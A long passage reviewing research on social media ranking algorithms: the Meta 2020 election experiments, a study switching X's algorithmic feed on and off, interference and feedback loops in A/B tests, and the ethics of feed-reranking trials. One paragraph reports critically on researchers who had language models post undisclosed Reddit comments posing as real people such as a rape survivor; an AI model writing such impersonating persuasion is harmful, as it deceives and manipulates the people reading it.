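People with the chronological feed also used the platforms less. The volunteers were already keen users. Those with the algorithm spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithm group. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed increased their time on TikTok by 36% and on YouTube by 20%, so some of them partly replaced one algorithm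 with another.

Despite all this, the researchers detected no significant effect of the chronological feed on how divided people were on issues, how much they disliked the other party (*affective polarisation*), how much they knew about politics, or whether they reported voting.

Two related experiments on Facebook produced similar results. In one, removing reshared posts cut the share of political news in people's feeds by more than half and left them less well informed about the news, but no less polarised. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other, in which researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance, and describe these estimates as precise.

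The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, offered several possible reasons for the result in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023). Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been around for years, and people also get information elsewhere. In remarks to the *Washington Post* that Reason magazine quoted, Tucker said the result could not show what the world would be like without the previous 10 to 15 years of social media.

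Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they published. But Michael Wagner, appointed by the project to observe its work, concluded that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

### Meta's emergency changes

After the election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the chronological-feed paper did not report these changes, even though they altered the feed used as its baseline. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of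 news views fell by about 24% during a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment.

Guess's team reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, a rough calculation suggests that the algorithmic feed would otherwise have contained about 3.4% untrustworthy content instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed contained about 4.4%, so the gap between the feeds would shrink from 41% to about 22%. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the correction may well be smaller. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have inflated their estimate.

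On this evidence, the algorithm probably still reduced the amount of untrustworthy content people saw compared with the chronological feed, but by less than the original paper suggests. The null results on attitudes are harder to correct. If Facebook's usual algorithm polarised people more than the emergency version, the experiment would have missed part of that effect.

The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their conclusions stood. They added that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner agreed that Facebook had announced them, but said the researchers had not discussed them widely.

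Meta had an obvious reason for the changes unrelated to the study, but outsiders do not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues observe that the researchers registered their plans in advance, while platforms do not register even major changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was under study could therefore make its algorithm look better for a few months. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* adds that outsiders cannot easily replicate results that depend on a platform's own classifiers and categories.

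### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues did not need X's permission because in 2023 anyone could choose between its algorithmic For You feed and its chronological Following feed. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each one a feed at random and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they stayed on it always or most of the time. In the main analysis, the researchers grouped everyone by assigned feed, including those who ignored the instruction, because dropping them could make the groups less comparable.

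This produced two experiments. In one, some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on. In the other, some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm switched it off. The rest of each group kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on, in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
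|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

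None of the effects of switching off is statistically significant. The effects of switching on are significant, but their confidence intervals are wide, so the shift in policy priorities could be anywhere from under 1 point to nearly 9.

The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side or how satisfied they were with their lives. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this shift to the right, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

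The difference between the effects of switching on and switching off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the two changes in policy priorities would add up to about zero. They add up to 5.6 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points based on the published figures.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm influences whom people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of those in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

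People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. This changed their Following feeds, even though X's algorithm does not rank those feeds. At the end of the study, conservative accounts' share of posts in their Following feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The researchers found no such difference before the experiment.

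This could explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Suppose the gardener follows three campaigners against hose bans after seeing them in the For You feed. Their posts will still appear if the gardener moves to the Following feed. People who had used the algorithm for years would have come to follow many accounts this way, and they kept following them during the experiment.

The evidence for each step is reasonably good, but nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The explanation instead combines results from people who started with different feeds and who may differ in how they respond. People had to choose the chronological feed, so those who used it may care more about controlling what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that unrecorded traits could contribute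 to it. The data on whom people followed are also limited, because only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names.

Seven weeks of posts in the For You feed could have changed people's views directly, rather than through the new accounts they followed. To separate these effects, researchers could switch the algorithm on for everyone, then switch it off for a random half and hide the newly followed accounts from some of that half. If the accounts sustain the change in views, the change should fade faster in people who no longer see them.

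These results show that a feed can have lasting effects through users' own choices, but they do not measure a feedback loop that runs through retraining. The gardener's follows would keep the campaigners in the Following feed even if X deleted its ranking model. A new follow can also change which posts X considers for the For You feed without any retraining. Gauthier and colleagues measured how recommendations influence behaviour, which is one part of the loop. They did not observe when X retrained its model or what the model learned from participants, so they did not measure how much the change in behaviour affected later recommendations. The bedtime-video experiment on a Chinese app came closer to measuring this, because the platform's own recommendations stayed different after the boost ended.

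### Do the Meta and X results conflict?

In both experiments, people who switched from an algorithmic to a chronological feed showed no detectable change in their political attitudes. On X, switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed also had no effect on affective polarisation, one of the main outcomes in the Meta study. The rightward shift on X appeared among people who switched in this second direction, which the Meta study did not test.

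Gauthier and colleagues argue that the null results on Facebook and Instagram also arose because users kept following the same accounts. They cite experiments in which people left Facebook and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. A 2018 experiment reduced political polarisation, and a 2020 experiment reduced support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes, because people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends and groups there, stop seeing its advertisements and spend their time differently.

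The Meta experiment was larger and longer than the one on X and should have been better at detecting small effects, so size and length do not explain the contrast. Differences between the platforms may matter more. Political posts made up about half of what participants saw on X, but only 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds. The teams used different methods to classify posts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. X's algorithm also gave more prominence to conservative posts, and an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not have moved average opinion.

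The studies also differed in timing. The Meta study took place during a presidential election, when people were hearing about politics from many sources and may have been harder to persuade. The X study took place in the summer of 2023, and its questions covered current events on which opinions may have been less settled. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi described the results as complementary to the Meta findings. He suggested that X's algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative content in that period.

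Persistence is therefore a good explanation for why switching the algorithm off changed so little on X, and a plausible one for Facebook. It does not show that switching Facebook's algorithm on would have changed people's views. To test that, researchers would need people who had never used the ranked feed. Few people on Facebook fit that description by 2020, so new users would be the obvious group.

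The experiments also measure lasting attitudes, which may move less than immediate reactions. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked people about individual tweets. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. If such reactions fade within hours, a survey weeks later could miss them.

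X has since replaced the ranking system that participants used in 2023, so the 4.7-point shift may not apply to its current feed. But the accounts that people began following under the old system may still be in their feeds.

### Publishing and requiring experiments

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered, so they could not test, for example, what would happen if X reduced the weight on replies. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024), in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency*, argue that outsiders should be able to run such tests on the platforms themselves. Regulators want to know whether recommender systems cause harm and which changes would reduce it, and experiments are the most reliable way to find out. With experimental results, regulators could also set rules about outcomes, such as effects on mental health, instead of banning particular designs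 that companies may soon replace.

They find the alternatives too limited. People may behave differently on a mock platform. Browser extensions let researchers alter a real feed, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. But extensions do not work in mobile apps, where more than four-fifths of social media use may take place. Partnerships like the one with Meta are rare, and the company decides whether they happen.

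One remedy would be to publish the experiments that platforms have already run. Large platforms run hundreds a week and rarely release the results. Facebook's leaked documents mention a test that compared engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed, and another that removed most of the company's safety measures from some users' feeds. Thorburn and colleagues point to a Minnesota law, due to take effect in July 2025, that would require platforms to release experimental results. They also think the DSA's data-access rules probably cover past experiments, though not new ones.

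They would go further and require platforms to run experiments that outsiders propose. A scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation could choose the proposals, which would also need ethical approval. Outside researchers would then design each test, and the platform's engineers would help carry it out.

One objection is cost, and Thorburn and colleagues leave open whether platforms or research funders should pay. Simple experiments can be cheap. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants $3 each for completing both surveys and staying on their assigned feed, about $15,000 in total, excluding the survey company's fees and the researchers' time. For a platform, the main drawback may be lost engagement. If a chronological feed cuts use by a fifth, keeping 1% of users on one would reduce total time on the platform by about 0.2%. That is a small loss for a permanent comparison group,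 though companies do care about changes of that size.

Companies may also object that experiments would expose trade secrets or users' data. Thorburn and colleagues consider the privacy risks manageable. For instance, researchers could send their analysis to the platform and get back only the results, without handling individual records. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because researchers cannot request the results of an experiment they don't know about.

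Ethical approval usually requires participants' consent, whereas platforms rely on their terms of service when they run their own tests. Requiring consent protects users but makes the sample less typical. The volunteers in the Meta study used Facebook and Instagram far more than most people, so the researchers weighted the results to represent ordinary users.

A US law that forced a platform to reorder posts might also violate the First Amendment, even if academics designed the experiment without government influence. Thorburn and colleagues concede that direct mandates may be possible only in other countries.

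Mandatory disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for harm. A platform that must publish its findings on teenagers' mental health might stop measuring it. For this reason, Thorburn and colleagues want outsiders to be able to start some experiments themselves. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can choose which results to release. Suppose a platform tests 200 changes that have no effect on users' wellbeing. At the usual 5% threshold, about ten will appear to have an effect by chance, and about five of those will look like improvements. A company that published only those five could appear to be making its users happier. To prevent this, a law could require platforms to register each experiment and its outcomes before it starts, and to log major changes to the ordinary feed while it runs.

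## Why a short or small experiment can miss the loop

A registered experiment with published results can still get a feedback loop wrong. When a platform tries a new ranking rule on 1% of its users, it wants to know what would happen if everyone had the rule. The test answers that question only if each person's outcome depends on their own version of the feed and on nobody else's. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA:

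Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, z_N) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the version that person i gets, and Yᵢ is that person's outcome. *Interference* occurs when one person's assignment affects another person's outcome. Recommender systems produce it because users influence each other, creators adapt to what the platform rewards, and data from both experimental groups usually train the same model.

### How the groups mix

Suppose the gardener gets the new rule and a neighbour does not. The gardener sees more tomato videos and sends some to the neighbour, who starts watching them too. The neighbour's feed then changes without the rule, so comparing users with and without the rule understates its effect. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that researchers can never fully isolate a control group from the choices of treated users.

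Creators respond to what the whole platform rewards, and few would notice a change that affects 1% of viewers. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a redesign of the thumbnails in a recommendation feed. Tests before each of two launches found no clear effect, but analyses after the launches found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, think creators may have changed their thumbnails to suit the new format. They give no figures, and something else may have changed around the launches, so the evidence is only suggestive.

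The evidence that creators react to exposure at all is better. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) limited how many viewers some creators could reach on a large content platform. Creators whose view time on new content fell by 32.1% posted 2.4% less, and those whose view time fell by 46.3% posted 3.6% less.

The shared model is the least visible route, because it can connect people who have never met. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. In one test on a global recommender system, the platform boosted recently published material in a random 25% of countries. The model learned from the extra clicks which new items people liked, then recommended those items elsewhere too. Among the control countries, viewing of recent material rose more in those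 whose tastes overlapped heavily with those of treated countries. This is a before-and-after correlation, but a shared model would produce the same pattern.

### Why the test reports 2 points instead of 10

The loop model shows how large the error can be. Suppose a change adds 2 percentage points of gardening posts, the gain is 0.8, and 1% of users get the change. One model learns from everybody, so what returns after each retraining cycle depends on m, the average shift across all users:

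treated(n+1) = 2 + 0.8·m(n)

control(n+1) = 0.8·m(n)

m(n) = 0.01·treated(n) + 0.99·control(n)

Combining these lines gives m(n+1) = 0.02 + 0.8·m(n), which settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 points. The model then returns 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points to every user. The treated group settles at 2.08 points and the control group at 0.08, so the measured difference is 2 points.

If the platform releases the change to everyone, the average push is 2 points rather than 0.02, and the shift approaches 10 points, as before.

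Now suppose each group has its own model, trained only on its own data. The control group stays at zero. The treated group behaves like a small platform on which everyone has the change, so its shift goes 2, 3.6, 4.88, 5.90, 6.72 and continues towards 10. A test that stops after five cycles measures a shift of about 6.7.

| Design | Treated group | Control group | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
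| Shared model, 1% treated | 2.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Shared model, 50% treated | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Shared model, 99% treated | 9.92 | 7.92 | 2 |
| Separate models, five cycles | 6.72 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Separate models, many cycles | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Pooling the data makes the test miss 8 of the 10 points, and running it longer doesn't help because the measured difference is 2 points in every cycle. Stopping early makes the test miss 3.3 points, but running it longer reduces that error. In this model, treating a larger group doesn't change the reported difference, although it shifts the results of both groups substantially.

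Real platforms fall between the two extremes, because a person's own history usually affects their feed more than a stranger's does. If half of what the system learns for each group comes from that group's own behaviour, the reported effect is 2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 3.3 points. This may be why the bedtime-video experiment could detect a lasting change despite a shared model. Luo and colleagues note that only 10% of users were treated and that each user's feed depended mostly on their own viewing. They still expect some leakage and treat their estimates as lower bounds.

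Zheng and Zhao worry mainly that small tests lead companies to reject good ideas, but the same error can also hide harm. If the 2 points were angry posts instead of gardening posts, a platform could truthfully report a small effect and then cause one five times as large.

### When the worse system wins

Pooled data can even reverse the result. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares a "greedy" recommender, which always picks whatever has worked best so far, with one that sometimes tries other options. On its own, the greedy system can permanently drop a good option after a few unlucky results. Its losses then grow in proportion to the number of users it serves.

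When two systems share data during a test, the exploring system keeps trying the option that the greedy system neglects, and the greedy system learns from the results without showing anyone a risky choice. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy system's total losses then stay below a fixed limit while the exploring system's continue to grow. The greedy system wins the test, but it would do worse than the exploring system if the platform released it to everyone. The test still picks the better system if the worse one's fault is that it explores too much.

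Something similar could happen with a safety feature. Suppose one version of a feed asks people whether posts upset them and the other does not. If both train on the answers, both will learn to avoid upsetting posts, so the survey will look useless in the test. The damage would appear only after the platform dropped the survey for everyone.

Li and colleagues propose a check that needs no separate models. As the platform gives the apparent winner more traffic, it should watch the average result across all users. If that average gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong system.

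### Separating the data

The most direct remedy is to train each group's model only on that group's behaviour. Brennan and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. An ordinary test sometimes overstated by nearly tenfold how often people accepted a system's recommendations. Separating the data reduced this error but introduced another. A model with less data makes worse recommendations, and the decline is larger for some models than for others. It helps to make the groups the same size and leave everyone else out of the comparison.

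Separation also takes a lot of computing resources. Li and colleagues explain that a platform would have to keep separate counts of likes and separate copies of the networks that interpret text and images for each of many simultaneous tests. *Weighted training* is a compromise that takes fewer resources. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), an extra model predicts which group each record probably came from. Each group's recommender can then give less weight to records that its own group would rarely have produced, though this correction is only as accurate as the extra model's predictions.

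Creators can still serve both groups even when the groups' data are separate. A platform can prevent this by dividing the creators as well, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. Shen and colleagues measured how much this reduced viewing at Snap. They gave every group the same recommendation policy, so that any difference came from the design. One group of viewers could see new material from 70% of creators and another from 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new material and completed 19.0% fewer stories. In a smaller cell, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%.

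Most of this loss should cancel out when both groups are equally restricted, and the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. But the test then measures the change on a worse platform than the one where it will be used. The researchers estimate that keeping the loss of viewing time below 5% requires putting 47% of all viewers and creators in each group, which leaves room for only one test at a time.

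Small groups also reduce *statistical power*, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. The smallest effect a test can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so cutting each group from 10% of users to 2% makes that smallest effect about 2.2 times as large. Using a separate model for each group adds noise, because two copies of the same system can drift apart by chance and each copy affects its whole group at once. A platform can measure this drift by first running the same experiment without the change being tested.

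### Assigning whole regions

A platform can instead assign entire communities, cities or countries to one version. Friends then mostly get the same version, local creators face one set of incentives, and much of the data that shapes a region's recommendations comes from people with that version. If 90% of what the system learns for a region comes from that region, the reported effect in the loop model is 2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 7.1 of the full 10 points. If the system learns equally from everyone everywhere, both versions still learn from the same data, and the reported effect is again 2 points.

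The country test that Brennan and colleagues studied shows that national borders do not fully isolate the groups in an experiment. In their simulation, grouping similar users reduced the error less than separating the data did, but it left both models with enough data.

Randomising by region can greatly reduce statistical power, because people in one region share holidays, news and weather. Suppose a platform tests a million users in 50 regions of 20,000, and just 1% of the variation in their behaviour comes from differences between regions. The standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + (19,999 × 0.01), or about 201, so the million users provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. With very few regions, the confidence intervals also become unreliable. In simulations in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026), 95% confidence intervals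 contained the true effect only about 82% of the time when there were ten or fewer regions.

### Switching everyone on and off

In a *switchback experiment*, a platform gives everyone in a market the new version for a while, then the old one, and repeats this many times. Everyone in the market has the same version at any given time, so people using one version can't directly affect people using the other. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use switchbacks to test prices and dispatch rules.

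Switches between versions need careful timing. In *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, Hu (2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that alternates between two versions every hour. The morning rush then falls under the same version every day, so a difference caused by the rush can look like an effect of that version. Hu shows that drawing the length of each period at random, with a suitable rule, cuts the worst-case squared error by at least 32% compared with tossing a coin to choose the version for each fixed-length block.

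Switchbacks also need many periods, because a million users who switch together count as one assignment. In Pankratev's simulation of 200 regions, an ordinary analysis needed two weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Using machine learning to adjust for predictable variation reduced that to about three days.

But these results depend on effects ending soon after the switch. Hu's method assumes that today's outcome depends only on the versions people had within a fixed recent period, and it uses only observations made after one version has run for at least that long. A feedback loop can violate this assumption badly. If the platform in the worked example switches versions after every retraining cycle, the shift alternates between 5.6 points with the change on and 4.4 with it off. The test's estimate is 1.1 points, even lower than the pooled test's.

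Longer periods reduce the error, but a full 10-point shift takes 14 retraining cycles to fade to less than half a point. With weekly retraining, only three such periods fit in a year, far too few for a reliable comparison. And if people have acquired a new taste or followed new accounts, as they did on X, the "off" periods may never return to the old baseline.

Simulations confirm the problem. In *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), the simplest switchback estimate missed essentially all of a delayed effect. When each item stayed on one version for all 14 days, the estimate missed only the first day's share. Pankratev found that, with severe carryover, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. The most precise method then found a significant effect in the wrong direction 38% of the time, compared with 11% for the plain analysis, because it had a narrower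 margin of error around a biased estimate. Pankratev also cites research on a ride-hailing platform in which 68% of 890 estimated effects changed sign as the treatment lasted longer.

### Waiting longer, or predicting the rest

A *long-term holdout* keeps a small random group on the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched to the new one. This avoids the error from stopping early, but not the error from pooling. In the row for 99% treated, the release has moved almost everyone by about 10 points, but the holdout has also moved by 7.92, so the measured difference is still 2 points. To avoid the pooling error, the holdout needs a model that learns only from its own members, or a feed that needs no ranking model.

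Twitter's 1% control group, the best-known example, had a chronological feed with no ranking model to contaminate, but its users still saw tweets from people who had adapted to the algorithm. A 1% holdout is also imprecise, because comparing it with the other 99% gives a margin of error about five times as wide as splitting the same users evenly.

The bedtime-video experiment shows what a short test can miss, even though it was not a permanent holdout. The boost altered only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to treated users each day. During the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in their feeds was 1.46% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about people's looks was 1.11% higher. Over the following eight weeks, the difference for celebrity videos shrank to 0.58% while the difference for videos about looks grew to 1.63%, a reversal that a test ending with the campaign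 would have missed.

Companies that cannot wait for long-term results use a *proxy*, a short-term measure that they expect to predict those results. A good proxy can greatly increase an experiment's statistical power, because it responds sooner and often varies less than the long-term outcome. It works only if the change being tested affects the long-term outcome mainly through the proxy. A company can check this against past experiments but can never fully guarantee it for a new kind of change. At Pinterest, for example, an overall gain in engagement hid negative trends among less regular users.

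An early estimate of the loop gain could serve as a proxy. With separate models, two consecutive increases in the treated group's shift are enough to forecast the final 10 points, but an error of up to 0.16 points in the second increase could put the forecast anywhere from 7.3 to 18. In a pooled test, the difference does not grow, so the same method would forecast a final effect of 2, and the test would give no sign that this was wrong.

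Extrapolating from one scale to another can also fail. Shen and colleagues used the results from their 10% group to predict a 21.3% loss of viewing time in the 2% cell, but the loss they found was 29.8%.

### What an auditor should ask

A platform may cite an experiment to show that a change is safe. An ordinary A/B test can be good evidence of the change's immediate effect on the people who got it, but an auditor needs answers to several more questions before applying the result to a full release.

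- Which parts of the system learned from both groups? The answer should cover like counts, retrieval models and text or image models as well as the final ranking model.
- How many times did each of these parts retrain during the test? Two weeks could mean fourteen cycles or none.
- Did the control group change too? At 1% treated, the drift in the worked example is too small to notice. At 50% it is 4 points, so the auditor should ask for both groups' results at every stage of the rollout, as well as the difference between them. (A larger trial also exposes more people to any harm.)
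- How many units did the platform assign independently? For a regional test this is the number of regions, and for a switchback it depends on the number of periods, whatever the number of users.
- How large a harm could the test have missed? "No significant effect" is weak reassurance if the confidence interval includes a 3-point rise in harmful posts. Even a pooled test that rules out anything above 0.5 points leaves room for 2.5 points after release if the gain is 0.8.
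- Did creators have time and reason to respond? If not, the test says little about what people will post once the new rule applies to everyone.
- What happened after earlier launches? A company that keeps proper holdouts can compare its past test results with what followed. If releases have regularly had larger effects than the tests predicted, the auditor should expect the same of this one.

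## Testing changes to a feed without harming people

Suppose a platform wants to spare the gardener the angry posts about hose bans. It could use a language model to label these posts as hostile, push them down the feed or replace them with calmer ones. Each of these is an *AI-enabled intervention*, a change that uses a model to relabel, rerank or add content. Even a well-intended intervention creates a new recommendation policy, and nobody knows how people will respond until some of them have tried it.

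In a recent trial, a change meant to help users seems to have harmed them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension, which alters web pages on the user's own computer, to hide rude or disrespectful posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks, people with the filter had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group, by 0.15 standard deviations. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12.1 percentage points. Symptoms were still elevated at week 12, so this was probably more than a brief adjustment period.

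The extension hid a similar amount of content at random for some of the control group, with no detectable effect on their mental health, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular. People with the filter also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for those who normally saw more posts from ordinary people than from big accounts. An angry post about hose bans might come from the gardener's sister, and hiding it also hides what is on her mind. The researchers suggest that platforms could label such posts and let users decide whether to read them.

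The analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, so other teams should try to repeat it. But dropout did not depend on whether people had the filter, and the results were similar during and outside an election campaign.

### Two trials of reranked feeds

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, is good evidence that reranking can change how people feel about their political opponents. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, all US Democrats or Republicans. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the method in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*.

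For three days, a browser extension only recorded what people saw. For the next seven days, it sent each batch of posts to a server, where GPT-3.5 checked the political ones for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party and support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In a second experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

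The day after the trial, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because feelings shifted in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted.

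When asked inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported being about 5 points angrier. The final survey showed no significant effect on emotions. All participants used X in a desktop browser and had feeds with at least 5% political content, so the results may not apply to other users. The researchers did not measure how long the change in warmth lasted.

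The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer. It began as a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce social conflict. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one algorithm at about $50,000. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

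- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- The fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

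Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The team's wider measure of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. The team measured ten main outcomes, so even if none had really changed, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. However, the result is similar to the one on X, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

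The side effects matter as much for safety. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Adding news had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but also the largest negative effect on people's experiences, so a team that measured only polarisation might have chosen it. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. The trial found no overall effect on wellbeing.

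### Consent on Facebook, on Reddit and in the trials

Two earlier experiments caused public anger because nobody had asked the people involved for permission. In one, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 to see whether this changed the emotional tone of what they wrote. It did, but by at most about one word in a thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014, treating users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the experiment fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

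In the second case, from November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers presented the accounts as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and tailored some of the arguments to guesses about a person's age, gender and politics. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible, but could not require them to do so. According to the moderators, the team also began personalising its comments without consulting the committee again. After an outcry, the researchers agreed not to publish, and the university formally warned the lead researcher.

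| Test | People affected | Consent | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | 689,003 users | Facebook's general data policy | Cornell's board decided it was outside its remit |
| Reddit, 2024–25 | Forum users who read or answered the AI comments | None | Zurich's committee gave advice that was not binding |
| Reranking on X, 2024 | 1,256 volunteers | Explicit, with the right to leave | A university ethics board approved it |
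| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 2024–25 | 9,386 volunteers | Explicit | UC Berkeley's ethics board approved it |

Hancock worked on both the Facebook study and the later one on X. Both studies changed the emotional content of people's feeds, but the participants on X had agreed to take part and could stop at any time.

Explicit consent can still leave people poorly informed. Volunteers who know what an extension does may answer surveys differently, so researchers often hold back the details. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues advertised their study as a paid chance to improve one's social media experience, and the ads didn't disclose what the extension did. The extension probably made the experience worse for some people. Researchers can avoid most of this conflict by describing every version a person might get and its foreseeable risks, and keeping only the assignment secret. A volunteer on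 X would then know that the feed might become more hostile, but not whether it would. Researchers should explain everything when the study ends.

### Who else a test can hurt

Participants cannot consent on behalf of the followers who see what they share. In the X experiment that added hostile posts, the treatment group reshared 1.07% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and a few heavy sharers could account for it, but the trial could not rule out that the added posts made participants share more with their followers. Researchers should therefore measure what participants share and write as well as how they feel.

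Trials also collect text written by other people. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 196 million items that participants saw, and other people must have written most of them. Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by deleting names and keeping only the text they need.

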